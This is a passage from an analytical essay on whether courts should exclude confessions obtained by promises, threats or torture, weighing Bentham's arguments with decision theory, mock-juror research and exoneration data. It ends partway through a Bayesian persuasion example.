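English law has since moved a long way towards Bentham's position. Twining notes that it now has almost no rules about the weight of evidence or the number of witnesses, and that nearly all of Bentham's main targets had disappeared by 1900. But Twining does not credit Bentham with these changes, because they came piecemeal and needed the support of a legal profession that Bentham had insulted. Lawyers have also not accepted his whole case. The prevailing theory is still Thayer's, under which courts admit all relevant evidence unless a clear ground of policy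 or law excludes it. The rule against involuntary confessions survives as one of those exceptions, and Twining thinks some safeguards for accused people are worth keeping.

### Delay, expense and vexation

Bentham accepted some limits on what courts should hear, because procedure also has the indirect end of avoiding delay, expense and vexation when they outweigh the benefit of the evidence. Vexation means the distress and trouble that legal proceedings cause people. A court might reasonably refuse to bring a witness from the other side of the world to settle a trivial debt, even if the witness would certainly tell the truth.

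These exceptions require weighing drawbacks against benefits in each case, unlike a rule that excludes a whole class of statements. Yet Bentham did recognise one fixed exception concerning confessions. Under the heading of vexation, the *Introductory View* lists what a Catholic tells a priest in confession among the evidence that courts ought not to admit. Courts ought to demand evidence of what a client tells a lawyer, however.

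In the *Rationale of Judicial Evidence*, Bentham imagines someone defending the lawyer's silence on the grounds that "to betray a trust is treachery" and that treachery is immoral. Impey made a similar objection to using Chattoor's confession, which he said would be a breach of faith. Bentham answers that if the law required lawyers to disclose confessions, clients would know it and would stop confessing to them, so there would be no trust to betray. A guilty client would merely get less help "in the way of concerting a false defence", and an innocent client would have nothing to fear because he would have nothing to confess.

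The answer works only for people who know the rule before they speak. Chattoor spoke because the postmaster had already promised to forgive him, so a new rule could not have undone his reliance on that promise. Bentham also assumes that an innocent client has nothing damaging to disclose. But an innocent man may have quarrelled with the victim or visited the house on the day of the murder, and he may need to tell his lawyer this to get useful advice.

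Bentham's argument is also difficult to extend to confessions made under pressure, because he assumes from the outset that the client who confesses is guilty. When the police have threatened or deceived a suspect, the court is still trying to find out whether the suspect is guilty.

### Self-incrimination and coercion

Bentham lists self-incrimination among the grounds that can never justify exclusion, although being made to incriminate oneself is distressing and so might seem to fall under vexation. He argues in the *Rationale* that self-incrimination is hard on a person because of the punishment that follows, and that nobody proposes to abolish punishment because it is hard.

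He was equally dismissive of the idea that fairness requires giving a defendant some chance of escape. Lee notes that Bentham called this "the foxhunter's reason", because hunters give a fox a head start for sport. Bentham thought a trial should not be a sport, and that an advantage that helps a guilty defendant escape serves no purpose a court ought to have.

Both replies are most convincing when a guilty defendant faces ordinary questions in open court. Bentham believed that innocent people want to speak. An 1825 English edition of his work on evidence contains the line "Innocence claims the right of speaking, as guilt invokes the privilege of silence". But many innocent students signed a confession in the study by Russano and colleagues, which casts doubt on his belief as a general rule. A right to say nothing would have been useful to people in their position.

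Bentham wrote about coercion itself in four manuscripts that he never published, two from the late 1770s and two from 1804. He defined torture as violent bodily pain that someone inflicts to compel a person to do something, and that stops as soon as the person complies. This definition covers even a mother who pinches her child to make him put down something he should not be playing with. Bentham thought torture could be justified when it would prevent or end a serious crime and cause less suffering than it avoided.

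In 1804 Bentham gave the example of a criminal who knows where others are torturing a hundred innocent people and refuses to say. He would have let officials torture the criminal to find the place. They could check the answer by going there, just as Plowden could check Chattoor's by looking for the diamonds. Torture used for legal proof was meant to establish who had committed a past crime, and there might be nothing to check the answer against. Bentham did not permit this use, because he thought torture must serve to prevent future harm.

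Bentham also thought torture was dangerous even when it produced true answers. He believed it was so effective that a magistrate who could use it would no longer need the public's cooperation, and could enforce laws that went against the people's interests. Permitting coercion could therefore change how officials behave in many other cases, which also matters when courts decide whether to accept its results.

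### Good's theorem

The British statistician I. J. Good gave a mathematical proof that hearing more evidence leads to better decisions, which Bentham had not done, in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). The principle, named by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, recommends using all the available evidence when estimating a probability. Good derived it from the more general aim of maximising expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and expected utility is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

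Suppose that someone must choose an action a without knowing which state of the world s is the true one. Let U(a, s) be the utility of taking action a when the state is s. If the person chooses without further evidence, the best they can do is:

V(without) = max over a of Σ P(s) U(a, s)

Here Σ adds up the terms for all the possible states, and "max over a" selects the action with the highest total. Now suppose that the person can first make an observation, whose possible results are e, and choose afterwards. The expected utility is then:

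V(with) = Σ P(e) × [max over a of Σ P(s | e) U(a, s)]

The outer sum runs over the possible results and the inner sum over the states. The proof that V(with) is never lower than V(without) takes three steps.

1. Let a* be the best action without the observation. By conservation of expected evidence, the probabilities P(s | e) average out to P(s). A person who observes e but takes a* regardless therefore has an expected utility of exactly V(without).
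2. For each result e, the best action given e is at least as good as a*, because a* is still available.
3. Averaging over the results, V(with) is at least as great as V(without).

The two are equal if a* remains a best action whatever the observation shows. If some possible result would make another action strictly better, V(with) is higher.

A court's choice between convicting and acquitting illustrates the theorem. Let the harm of acquitting a guilty person be 1 and the harm of convicting an innocent person be 10, in line with Blackstone's maxim. Conviction then again requires a probability of guilt above about 91 percent. Suppose the other evidence puts that probability at 80 percent and the police have promised forgiveness. The invented confession rates are the same as before, 80 percent for the guilty and 20 percent for the innocent.

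Among 100 such suspects, 80 are guilty and 20 are innocent. A court that excludes confessions acquits all 100, for a loss of 80. Suppose the court hears the confessions instead. 64 of the guilty suspects and 4 of the innocent ones have confessed, so a suspect who confessed has a 64/68, or 94 percent, probability of being guilty. The court therefore convicts those 68 and acquits the rest. It convicts 4 innocent people, for a loss of 40, and acquits 16 guilty ones, for a loss of 16. The total loss is 56, lower than 80, even though a promise induced the confessions and a few were false.

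The table repeats the calculation for groups with other shares of guilty suspects. It also shows the results for a court that ignores the promise and uses a likelihood ratio of 30 for every confession, the figure for suspects offered nothing, instead of the correct 4.

| Guilty suspects out of 100 | Cost if the court excludes | Cost if it discounts correctly | Cost if it ignores the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
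| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 128 |
| 80 | 80 | 56 | 56 |

Correct discounting never does worse than exclusion. In the first two rows they do equally well, because a correctly discounted confession does not raise the probability of guilt above 91 percent and the court acquits everyone anyway. A confession that cannot change the verdict is superfluous in Bentham's sense, if no other evidence is still to come.

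The theorem concerns averages, so evidence can still mislead a court in some cases. In the bottom row, four innocent people go to prison only because the court heard their confessions. Exclusion would spare them, but it would also free 64 guilty people, or 16 for every innocent person spared. That is more than the ten wrongful acquittals that the example treats as being as bad as one wrongful conviction.

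The American philosopher Larry Laudan defended the admission of relevant evidence on similar grounds. Lee writes that Laudan turned Bentham's search for truth into a project of reducing errors. In *Truth, Error, and Criminal Law* (2006), Laudan argued that when society sets the standard of proof, the degree of certainty that a conviction requires, it should decide how much worse it is to convict the innocent than to acquit the guilty. The other rules of a trial should then aim for as few errors as possible. On this view, a court that demands 91 percent certainty and also excludes good evidence to protect defendants counts the same concern twice.

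Laudan's argument is a good reply to anyone who defends exclusion merely because false convictions are terrible. It is weaker if hearing a statement makes the court's estimate of guilt less accurate, since a high standard of proof gives little protection when the estimate is wrong. In the middle row of the table, the court that ignores the promise demands 91 percent certainty and believes it has 95, but only 73 percent of the people it convicts are guilty.

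### The premises of the argument

Good's theorem supports Bentham only if four conditions hold:

- The person who weighs the statement applies the right likelihood ratio.
- Using the statement does not change which statements people will produce.
- The accuracy of the decision is all that matters.
- Hearing the statement costs nothing.

Bentham himself dropped the condition that hearing evidence is free when he made exceptions for delay, expense and vexation. The theorem is easy to adjust for these burdens. In the example with 80 guilty suspects out of 100, hearing the confessions reduces the total harm of wrong verdicts from 80 to 56. That is a reduction of 0.24 per suspect, or about a quarter of the harm of one wrongful acquittal. A court should hear a confession if the burden of doing so is smaller than that. With 20 or 40 guilty suspects, hearing the confessions doesn't reduce the harm,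 so even a small burden would justify leaving them out.

People who defend exclusion on grounds of reliability deny that fact-finders apply the right ratio. In the middle row of the table, a court that ignores the promise incurs a loss of 128, more than three times the loss from exclusion. Lee argues more generally that free proof assumes unregulated reasoning will correct itself, when it often amplifies bias. Lee concludes that scholars should worry less about which evidence courts admit and more about how courts justify their findings.

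But that criticism does not settle whether courts should exclude pressured statements. The court that ignores the promise does no worse than the others when 20 suspects in 100 are guilty, and it does better than the excluding court when 80 are. Its mistake matters only if its estimated probability of guilt crosses the threshold for conviction and the correct probability does not. The case for exclusion therefore depends on how badly people misjudge pressured statements, how often the misjudgment changes a verdict, and whether instructions like those Bentham proposed would correct it.

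Defenders of exclusion who appeal to deterrence accept that a court may weigh the confession correctly, but object that its willingness to use the confession affects how the police question the next suspect. Good's proof leaves out this effect because it takes the probabilities of the various statements as given. Suppose again that 80 of 100 suspects are guilty, but the police make no promises, and 60 percent of the guilty and 2 percent of the innocent confess. The average loss from hearing the confessions is then 36, compared with 56 when the police promise forgiveness. Once the police have obtained a confession with a promise, the court still does better to use it, since the loss under exclusion would be 80. But if using such confessions leads the police to make promises they would not otherwise have made, the loss rises from 36 to 56.

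Bentham knew that rules of evidence change what people say, since he predicted that clients would stop confessing to lawyers who had to disclose their confessions. He considered that change harmless. A change in police methods is harder to dismiss, because it affects innocent suspects as well as guilty ones. Twining makes a related criticism, that Bentham focused too narrowly on how judges decide cases. Many others, including investigators and the lawyers who negotiate guilty pleas, also draw conclusions from evidence, often considering what a court would accept.

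According to the dignity argument, accuracy is not all that matters. In Good's formula, the utility of a verdict depends only on the verdict and on whether the defendant is guilty, so a conviction has the same utility whether it rests on forced statements or fingerprints. Bentham could count the defendant's distress as vexation and weigh it against the benefits of a correct verdict, but he could not accept that the defendant has a claim against the court that no benefit, however large, could override. Impey seems to have thought that Chattoor had such a claim.

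## Excluding because people misjudge the weight

The classic statement of the reliability ground comes from *Rex v Warickshall*, an English case of 1783. Warickshall confessed after promises of favour, and her confession led to the discovery of stolen goods under her bed. The court let the prosecution use the goods but not the confession. It held that a confession obtained by "the flattery of hope, or by the torture of fear" is so questionable that "no credit ought to be given to it; and therefore it is rejected".

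The word "therefore" marks a step from how much a confession proves to whether a jury may hear it. The step is sound if "no credit" is exactly right, because a confession with a likelihood ratio of 1 is no evidence of guilt or innocence. But pressure seldom destroys a confession's value completely. In the cheating experiment by Russano and colleagues, guilty students confessed about twice as often as innocent ones even when the experimenter combined sympathy with a deal. Such a confession should be discounted, but excluding it requires the further claim that jurors will discount it so badly that they would do better never to hear it.

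Warickshall's confession was probably true. In the House of Lords' *A and others v. Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2005), a case about evidence that foreign officials may have obtained by torture, Lord Bingham pointed out that there is ordinarily no surer proof of a forced statement's reliability than real evidence found because of it. Yet the courts have never allowed such a find to make the confession admissible. A defender of the rule could reply that a jury needs the confession less once it knows about the goods, but a confession might still show whether the person who slept in the bed knew that the goods under it were stolen.

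Lord Bingham lists suggestions by English judges in 1852, 1914 and 1976 that threats and promises should affect a confession's weight and not its admissibility. The courts kept the exclusionary rule, which withholds relevant evidence from the person deciding the facts.

### When hearing nothing is the smaller error

Suppose that the other evidence puts the probability of guilt at 20 percent, and that the suspect confesses after the questioner uses both sympathy and a deal. The students' likelihood ratio for that combination was 2.02, which raises the probability to 34 percent. A fact-finder who treats the confession as if the questioner had used neither tactic applies a ratio of 7.67 and arrives at 66 percent, which is 32 points too high. A fact-finder who never hears the confession stays at 20 percent, which is 14 points too low, so exclusion is the smaller error.

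The comparison can come out the other way. Let R be the true likelihood ratio of a confession and U the larger ratio that the fact-finder uses. Exclusion makes the odds of guilt too low by a factor of R, and misjudgment makes them too high by a factor of U/R. Exclusion is therefore the smaller error when R is less than U/R, which is the same as:

U > R²

With both tactics, R² is about 4.1. A fact-finder who uses 7.67 is well above that and would be better off not hearing the confession. R² is about 20 with sympathy and excuses alone, and about 26 with the deal alone. In those cases, even a fact-finder who ignored the tactic would end up closer to the truth than one who never heard the confession.

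Verdicts follow the same pattern. Suppose a jury convicts only when it is at least 91 percent sure of guilt, the level that corresponds to Blackstone's maxim. If it ignores both tactics, it convicts a suspect who confessed once the other evidence makes guilt 57 percent likely, although it should wait until 83 percent. If it never hears the confession, it waits until 91 percent. Misjudging the confession therefore produces wrong verdicts across a range of 26 points, and excluding it does so across only 8. With sympathy and excuses alone, the jury should convict from 69 percent, so misjudging the confession produces wrong verdicts across 12 points and excluding it does so across 22.

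The reliability ground for exclusion therefore holds only if the pressure is heavy and the fact-finder largely overlooks it. Experiments can test whether real fact-finders do overlook it.

### What mock jurors and judges do with a pressured confession

Psychologists have mostly used mock jurors, who read about or watch a trial and then give a verdict. Saul Kassin and Lawrence Wrightsman published an early study, *Prior Confessions and Mock Juror Verdicts*, in 1980. In their second experiment, the average estimate of the probability of guilt was lowest when the defendant had not confessed, and rose progressively when he had confessed after a threat, after a promise, and unprompted. The mock jurors discounted both kinds of pressured confession, but they discounted those made after a promise less, whereas the *Warickshall* court had treated confessions prompted by hope and by fear alike.

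Kassin and Sukel (1997), in *Coerced Confessions and the Jury*, gave 85 psychology students a murder trial transcript that included a confession from a high-pressure interrogation, a confession from a low-pressure interrogation, or no confession. The judge either admitted the confession or ruled it inadmissible. The students did much of what jurors are supposed to do. They saw the high-pressure confession as less voluntary, remembered the judge's ruling correctly, and reported that the confession had influenced them less. But the confession still increased convictions, even among students who thought it was coerced, were told by the judge to ignore it, or said it had not affected them. The groups were small, averaging at most 17 students across at least five conditions.

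Judges can also give too much weight to confessions obtained under pressure. Wallace and Kassin, in *Harmless Error Analysis* (2011), asked 132 judges to decide a case. When the other evidence was weak, a confession made the judges more likely to convict, even if it came from a high-pressure interrogation. But the judges could set the confession aside when the researchers asked them to.

*The effect of confession evidence on jurors' verdict decisions* (Mindthoff, Ferreira and Meissner, 2024) is the fullest summary, a meta-analysis that combines 83 samples with 24,860 participants. Compared with no confession, a coerced confession increased convictions by 0.34 standard deviations (Hedges' g) and a noncoerced one by 0.70. These effects correspond to odds ratios of about 1.9 and 3.6. If 40 percent of mock jurors would convict without a confession, about 55 percent would convict after a coerced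 one and 70 percent after a noncoerced one.

### Failing to exclude and failing to discount

These results do not yet show that people misjudge pressured confessions. A confession with a ratio above 1 ought to increase convictions in some cases, so an increase is a mistake only if it is too large. Mindthoff and colleagues conclude that jurors "do not fully discount unreliable confessions", but a full discount would mean treating the ratio as 1. Similarly, the students who used a confession after the judge had told them to ignore it may still have given it the weight it deserved.

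Suppose that mock jurors put the probability of guilt at 40 percent when there is no confession and at 60 percent when the defendant has confessed after a promise. That increase corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2.25. Among Russano and colleagues' students, the ratio was 5.14 after a deal alone and 2.02 after a deal combined with sympathy. By that standard, the mock jurors would be too sceptical of a confession that followed a promise alone and about right if the questioner had also used sympathy.

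Whatever standard researchers choose, they also cannot check mock jurors' estimates against the truth, because a fictional defendant is neither guilty nor innocent.

Another approach is to ask how much of a confession's force people think survives the pressure. Multiplying the odds by a likelihood ratio adds its logarithm to the log odds, so that logarithm is a natural measure of force. If the students' rates are right, a confession obtained with both tactics has log 2.02 / log 7.67, or about 35 percent, of the force of one obtained with neither. The table compares this and the corresponding figures for single tactics with the share implied by the 2024 meta-analysis. That share depends on the assumption that a confession's effect on the log odds of convicting is proportional to the force people give it.

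| Evidence | Kind of pressure | Share of force that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Confession rates of accused students | Both tactics | 35% |
| Confession rates of accused students | Sympathy and excuses | 74% |
| Confession rates of accused students | Deal | 80% |
| Verdicts of mock jurors, 2024 meta-analysis | Coercion of various kinds | 49% |

On these figures, mock jurors discount a confession by about half on average, which is too much when interrogators used only one of the tactics and too little when they used both. Since real interrogators often combine tactics, discounting too little may be the more common mistake in practice.

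Even so, the mistake is too small to justify exclusion. A fact-finder who starts with the right ratio of 7.67 for an ordinary confession and keeps 49 percent of its force uses a ratio of about 2.7. With a prior of 20 percent, this leads to a belief of 40 percent, which is 6 points too high. Exclusion leaves the belief at 20 percent, which is 14 points too low.

The weak point in this calculation is its starting ratio, because if people give ordinary confessions far too much weight, half of that weight may still be far too much. With both tactics, exclusion is the smaller error if people give an ordinary confession a ratio above about 18. A fact-finder who believes that 60 percent of guilty people and only 2 percent of innocent ones confess without pressure starts from a ratio of 30. After removing half of the confession's force, they would still use a ratio of about 5, and would come closer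 to the truth if they never heard the confession.

That fact-finder's main error is about confessions in general rather than the effect of pressure. Excluding only pressured confessions would not correct that error when a suspect confessed under little or no pressure.

### Why jurors may misjudge, and whether instructions help

Psychologists explain both errors with the fundamental attribution error, people's tendency to attribute what others do to character or inner feelings and to overlook the situation. A juror who makes this error hears a confession as the product of guilt and gives too little thought to what an innocent person would have said in the same interrogation. *A Survey of Potential Jurors’ Perceptions of Interrogations and Confessions* (Mindthoff, Evans and colleagues, 2018) uses it to explain why mock jurors discounted coerced confessions more readily when the suspect was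 a juvenile or had a medical condition, circumstances that nobody blames on the suspect.

Jurors may also misread what happened before the questioning. In the United States, police must tell suspects in custody that they may stay silent and have a lawyer. In a mock-crime experiment that the survey cites, 81 percent of innocent suspects gave up these rights and agreed to talk, compared with 36 percent of guilty ones. If those rates applied to real suspects, agreeing to talk would be evidence of innocence, with a likelihood ratio for guilt of 0.44. It would lower a 20 percent probability of guilt to 10 percent. A juror who overlooks this starts with too high a probability of guilt, even if they discount the confession carefully.

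Some of these beliefs seem to be changing. In earlier surveys, potential jurors recognised certain tactics as coercive but did not think they were likely to produce false confessions. In 2018, Mindthoff and colleagues analysed answers from 825 people, who did make that connection but still underestimated the risk to young suspects. Respondents who knew of disputed cases took a more negative view of interrogations and confessions. Most of the respondents were students, and people who recognise a risk in a questionnaire may not allow for it when reaching a verdict.

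The respondents may even have been too sceptical of confessions. They thought that coercive tactics were more likely to lead to false confessions than to true ones. If this meant that innocent suspects give in more readily than guilty ones, a coerced confession would be evidence of innocence. Among the accused students, the innocent did not give in more readily. Publicised miscarriages of justice could lead jurors who once believed confessions too easily to believe them too little, and excluding confessions would then make the error worse.

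Bentham's remedy for misjudgment was instruction, and the evidence is fairly favourable to it. In the 2024 meta-analysis, Mindthoff and colleagues found that jury instructions reduced convictions when the confession was coerced but not when it was noncoerced. They call this a sensitivity effect, because the instructions helped jurors tell the cases apart. Expert testimony reduced convictions in both kinds of case, which they call a scepticism effect. An expert may therefore help to correct a general tendency to overrate confessions, while an instruction is better suited to jurors who discount too little for pressure. Neither result shows that jurors end up with the right ratio.

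Instructions to ignore evidence completely have worked less well. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence of all kinds, not only confessions, shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and telling jurors to disregard it did not remove the effect. Jurors may have complied better when the judge gave a reason. If the judge admitted evidence after an objection, the dispute drew attention to it.

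A newer study, *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (2025), tested four additions to the usual instruction:

- making jurors suspicious of the evidence
- giving them a substantive reason to disregard it
- having them commit to disregarding it
- having them advise future jurors

The first experiment tested every combination, and all four worked best together. The second used a fictional murder trial to compare this package with the standard instruction, with no objection to the evidence, and with a trial in which the evidence never came up. Mock jurors who received the package convicted significantly less often than the comparison groups. This is promising, but jurors who disregarded the evidence would convict as often as those who had never heard it, and a lower rate would mean that they had overcorrected.

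A court that wants to exclude a confession should therefore keep the jury from hearing it. If it wants the jury to give the confession less weight, a specific instruction seems to help. But Kassin and Sukel's results suggest a limit to what instructions can do. Some of their students were more likely to convict because of a confession they sincerely reported had not influenced them, and people cannot easily correct an influence they do not notice.

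### False confessions that led to convictions

Unlike fictional trials, real cases can involve a defendant who was in fact innocent. Kassin and colleagues, drawing on a 2004 study by Steven Drizin and Richard Leo, describe several ways to show that a confession was false. The supposed crime may never have happened, as when a murder victim turns up alive. The confessor may have been somewhere else at the time. Investigators may find the real culprit, or a forensic test such as DNA may rule the confessor out.

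Several organisations record exonerations, cases in which the authorities clear someone a court had convicted. Kassin and colleagues give the share of these cases that involved a false confession.

| Record | Cases covered | Share with a false confession | Share in homicide cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocence Project | DNA exonerations in the United States | Nearly 30% | 61% |
| National Registry of Exonerations | More than 3,600 exonerations of all kinds in the United States, 1989 to 2024 | 13% | 23% |
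| European Registry of Exonerations | 136 exonerations in 20 countries | 37% | 52% |

Of the two American records, the Innocence Project's includes cases in which a codefendant's confession implicated the innocent person, while the National Registry's 13 percent, roughly 470 people, covers only people who themselves confessed.

These percentages show what share of wrongly convicted people had confessed, not how likely a confession is to be false. To estimate that likelihood, researchers would also need to count true confessions. The known cases are also only part of the total. Kassin and colleagues point out that the records omit people whom the authorities cleared before trial, and innocent people who pleaded guilty to a lesser offence and so avoided further scrutiny.

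Drizin and Leo's study offers a more direct test of juries. They collected 125 proven false confessions, of which 37 reached trial. Mindthoff and colleagues' survey article reports that 30 of those 37 defendants, or 81 percent, were convicted. The sample probably leaves out false confessors whom juries acquitted, because people trying to free a prisoner look hard for proof of innocence, while few people do so for a defendant who has been acquitted. Even without that bias, the rate at which juries convict innocent confessors would not show whether they use the wrong ratio. We would also need to know how many guilty people confessed in similar circumstances, on similar evidence, and were convicted.

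The cases do show that trials sometimes fail to catch a false confession, and the harm extends beyond the person convicted. Kassin and colleagues describe a study by Norris and others of wrongful convictions in which DNA both cleared the innocent person and identified the culprit. It found 109 culprits who had escaped prosecution, 102 of whom had committed 337 further offences between them, including 43 homicides. Those numbers probably exaggerate how often culprits reoffend, since police are more likely to have DNA on file for people who have committed other crimes. But when a court convicts the wrong person of a real crime, it usually leaves the culprit free, so the harm of a false conviction includes much of the harm of a false acquittal. The risk of further crimes also counts against exclusion when it frees a guilty suspect whose confession was true.

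### When a confession changes the other evidence

Multiplying a confession's likelihood ratio by those of other items of evidence assumes that the items are independent given guilt or innocence. But a confession can change the other evidence. A witness who was unsure whether she recognised a suspect may become sure when the police tell her that he has confessed. A forensic examiner who knows of the confession may see a match in an ambiguous fingerprint. Kassin and colleagues attribute such effects to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information to fit what one already believes.

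A jury that treats the witness's identification as independent of the confession counts the confession twice, once directly and once through its effect on the witness. Suppose, using invented figures, that witnesses who know of no confession would pick out 60 percent of guilty suspects and 15 percent of innocent ones, a ratio of 4. If news of a confession persuades half of the witnesses who would otherwise have picked no one, the rates rise to 80 and 57.5 percent, and the ratio falls to about 1.4. The news adds identifications whether or not the suspect is guilty, just as pressure on a suspect adds confessions.

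The next table starts from a 20 percent probability of guilt and a pressured confession with a ratio of 2.02. In each row, the police have told the witness about the confession.

| What the jury does | Resulting belief in guilt |
|---|---|
| Hears both items and knows what influenced the witness | 41% |
| Hears both items and treats them as independent | 67% |
| Hears only the identification and thinks nothing influenced it | 50% |

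Excluding the confession at trial gives a better result than letting the jury count it twice. But it still leaves the jury too confident, because the confession influenced the witness's testimony, which they still hear. Exclusion may also make this overconfidence harder to correct, because a defence lawyer who wants to show that the witness changed her mind after learning of the confession would have to tell the jury about it.

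Contaminated evidence can also lead jurors to discount a confession less for the pressure used to obtain it. Mindthoff and colleagues cite an experiment by Shaked-Schroer and others in which potential jurors rated a high-pressure interrogation as less coercive when other evidence supported the confession. Supporting evidence is a good reason to think the suspect guilty, but it doesn't change how coercive the interrogation was. If a witness or an examiner gave that evidence only because they knew of the confession, the jury gives the confession more weight because of evidence that the confession itself produced.

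Kassin and colleagues propose not telling witnesses and forensic examiners about a confession, so that their judgments remain independent of it. This excludes the confession during the investigation, from people who do not need it to do their work. An examiner can compare two fingerprints without knowing what the suspect has said. The jury could then hear both the confession and the comparison, and multiply their likelihood ratios without counting the confession twice.

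The proposal would also help in cases that never reach a jury. An innocent person who has confessed may plead guilty because the evidence looks overwhelming, and Kassin and colleagues report that confessions make such pleas more likely. If the confession has also tainted the identification and the fingerprint match, the suspect and their lawyer may think a trial is hopeless even if a judge would exclude the confession. Evidence gathered without knowledge of the confession would let them judge the case more accurately before deciding how to plead.

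## Excluding to remove the reward for pressure

A court that uses a confession obtained by pressure, even a true one, gives the police a reason to pressure the next suspect. Deterrence would therefore remain a ground for exclusion even if every fact-finder discounted pressured confessions correctly, which would remove the reliability ground.

### From untrustworthy confessions to police misconduct

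American courts were slow to accept this argument. Oliver (2020), in *Prohibition's Fourth Amendment Confessions Rule*, finds that state courts in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries excluded confessions almost only because they might be false. They applied this rule strictly, and many of them reversed convictions because a questioner had told the suspect it would be "better" to confess. But when a forced confession led to physical evidence, the courts admitted the evidence and often the confession too.

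In a 1924 Kentucky case, an officer brutally mistreated a sixteen-year-old boy, who confessed and led the police to the murder weapon. The judges wrote that the officer deserved the maximum punishment, but they let the conviction stand. A rule that allows this rewards police brutality whenever it turns up evidence that confirms the confession.

The deterrence argument gained ground in the law on searches. During Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, police searches for liquor caused such anger that eighteen states began to exclude evidence from unlawful searches. Judges and commentators explained that police would have less reason to break the law if they could not use what they found. But state courts did not extend this reasoning to confessions. The U.S. Supreme Court came closer in 1924, in the case of Ziang Sung Wan, a seriously ill man whom police had questioned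 for a week about three murders. A lower court had called his confession voluntary because other evidence corroborated it. The Supreme Court reversed that decision, and Oliver points out that it cited its own cases on illegal searches.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Brown v. Mississippi* (1936) concerned three black men whom a jury had convicted of murdering a white farmer. Deputy sheriff Dial and other men hanged one of them, Ellington, from a tree, let him down and whipped him, but he still said he was innocent. Dial later whipped him again until he agreed to confess to whatever Dial dictated. Dial and others also whipped the other two defendants, Ed Brown and Henry Shields, who changed their confessions until they matched what their torturers wanted in every detail. Dial admitted the whippings in court. Apart from the confessions, there was no evidence worth putting to a jury, yet a week after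 the murder the trial court had sentenced all three men to death.

The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the convictions, holding that a state may not substitute "the rack and torture chamber" for the witness stand. According to *Torture and Truth* (Cloud, 1996), this was the first time the Court had reversed state convictions based on coerced confessions.

Oliver argues that the justices were already trying to deter torture, because they did not discuss reliability even though it was the defendants' strongest argument. The opinion only partly supports this reading. The justices called the methods "revolting to the sense of justice" and did not discuss how excluding the confessions would affect other police officers, so the opinion fits the dignity ground at least as well. The Court separated admissibility from truth more clearly in *Rogers v. Richmond* (1961), where it told judges to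 disregard completely whether the suspect had told the truth.

### A confession without police coercion

In August 1983, Francis Connelly walked up to a uniformed policeman in Denver and said he had murdered someone. The officer told him he had the right to remain silent, but Connelly wanted to talk, and he later showed detectives where he said the killing had happened. The next day he told his lawyers that voices had directed him. A psychiatrist found that Connelly had schizophrenia and that he believed the voice of God had ordered him to confess or kill himself.

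The Colorado courts excluded Connelly's confession because they found it was not the product of free will. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed them in *Colorado v. Connelly* (1986), holding that a confession is involuntary under the Constitution only if coercive police activity helped to produce it. The majority reasoned that the purpose of excluding evidence is to deter constitutional violations, and that the police had committed none. It accepted that a statement from someone in Connelly's condition "might be proved to be quite unreliable", but left that problem to the states' rules of evidence.

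Justice William Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that nothing corroborated the confession. No physical evidence linked Connelly to a killing. The police had a body on record, but they had not identified it as the woman he named, and nobody had verified that it was found at the place he showed them.

The majority was right that exclusion could not have deterred anyone here, since rules of evidence have no effect on hallucinations. But that makes exclusion pointless only if deterrence is its sole purpose. Someone concerned with reliability would ask how readily a person in a psychotic state confesses to a murder he did not commit, which does not depend on how the police behaved. Oliver regards the loss of this inquiry as the main drawback of the change from reliability to deterrence. The Supreme Court left the problem to evidence codes, which generally admit a relevant confession unless the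 risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value.

### Why correct discounting still rewards pressure

Suppose that half of all suspects are guilty and that a court convicts only when the probability of guilt exceeds 80 percent. This standard is right if convicting an innocent person is four times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. The court knows which tactics the police used and estimates guilt from the confession rates that Russano and colleagues found among students accused of cheating. It acquits everyone who denies guilt. The police choose the tactics and want as many convictions as possible.

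The last column of the table shows the total harm among 100 suspects, counting 1 for each guilty person acquitted and 4 for each innocent person convicted.

| Tactic | Guilt after confession | All suspects convicted | Guilty convicted | Innocent convicted | Harm per 100 suspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 26% | 46% | 6% | 39 |
| Deal | 84% | 43% | 72% | 14% | 42 |
| Minimization | 82% | 50% | 81% | 18% | 45.5 |
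| Both | 67% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50 |

The police gain nothing by using both tactics, because the court never convicts on the resulting confessions. Minimization alone almost doubles the number of convictions, so the police will choose it. Correct discounting therefore deters heavy pressure but rewards moderate pressure.

The court correctly believes that 82 percent of the people it convicts are guilty, so it has not misjudged any case. But it convicts three times as many innocent people as it would if the police used neither tactic, and the total harm is greater. If the court announced that it would exclude every confession obtained with either tactic, the police would do best to use neither, and the total harm would fall from 45.5 to 39.

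This result depends on how much worse it is to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. If it were only two and a half times as bad, minimization would cause less harm than no tactic (32 versus 34.5), because the extra true confessions would outweigh the extra false ones. A rule against minimization would then deter a tactic the court should welcome.

Discounting may also fail to deter heavy pressure when the other evidence is strong. Suppose the court requires 91 percent certainty, in line with Blackstone's maxim, and the other evidence already makes guilt 85 percent likely. Even a confession obtained with both tactics raises the probability to 92 percent, which is enough to convict. The police can obtain convictions in 80 percent of such cases by using both tactics, compared with 40 percent by using neither. Using both also raises the share of innocent suspects convicted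 from 6 to 43 percent.

### Persuading a judge who makes no mistakes

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how someone can benefit from choosing what evidence a perfectly rational judge will see. In its main example, 30 percent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses how to investigate, including which witnesses and forensic tests to use, but must report the result honestly.

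Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With an investigation that always reveals the truth, she convicts 30 percent. The prosecutor does best with one that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three sevenths of the innocent ones:

probability that the result points to guilt = 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

probability of guilt after such a result = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

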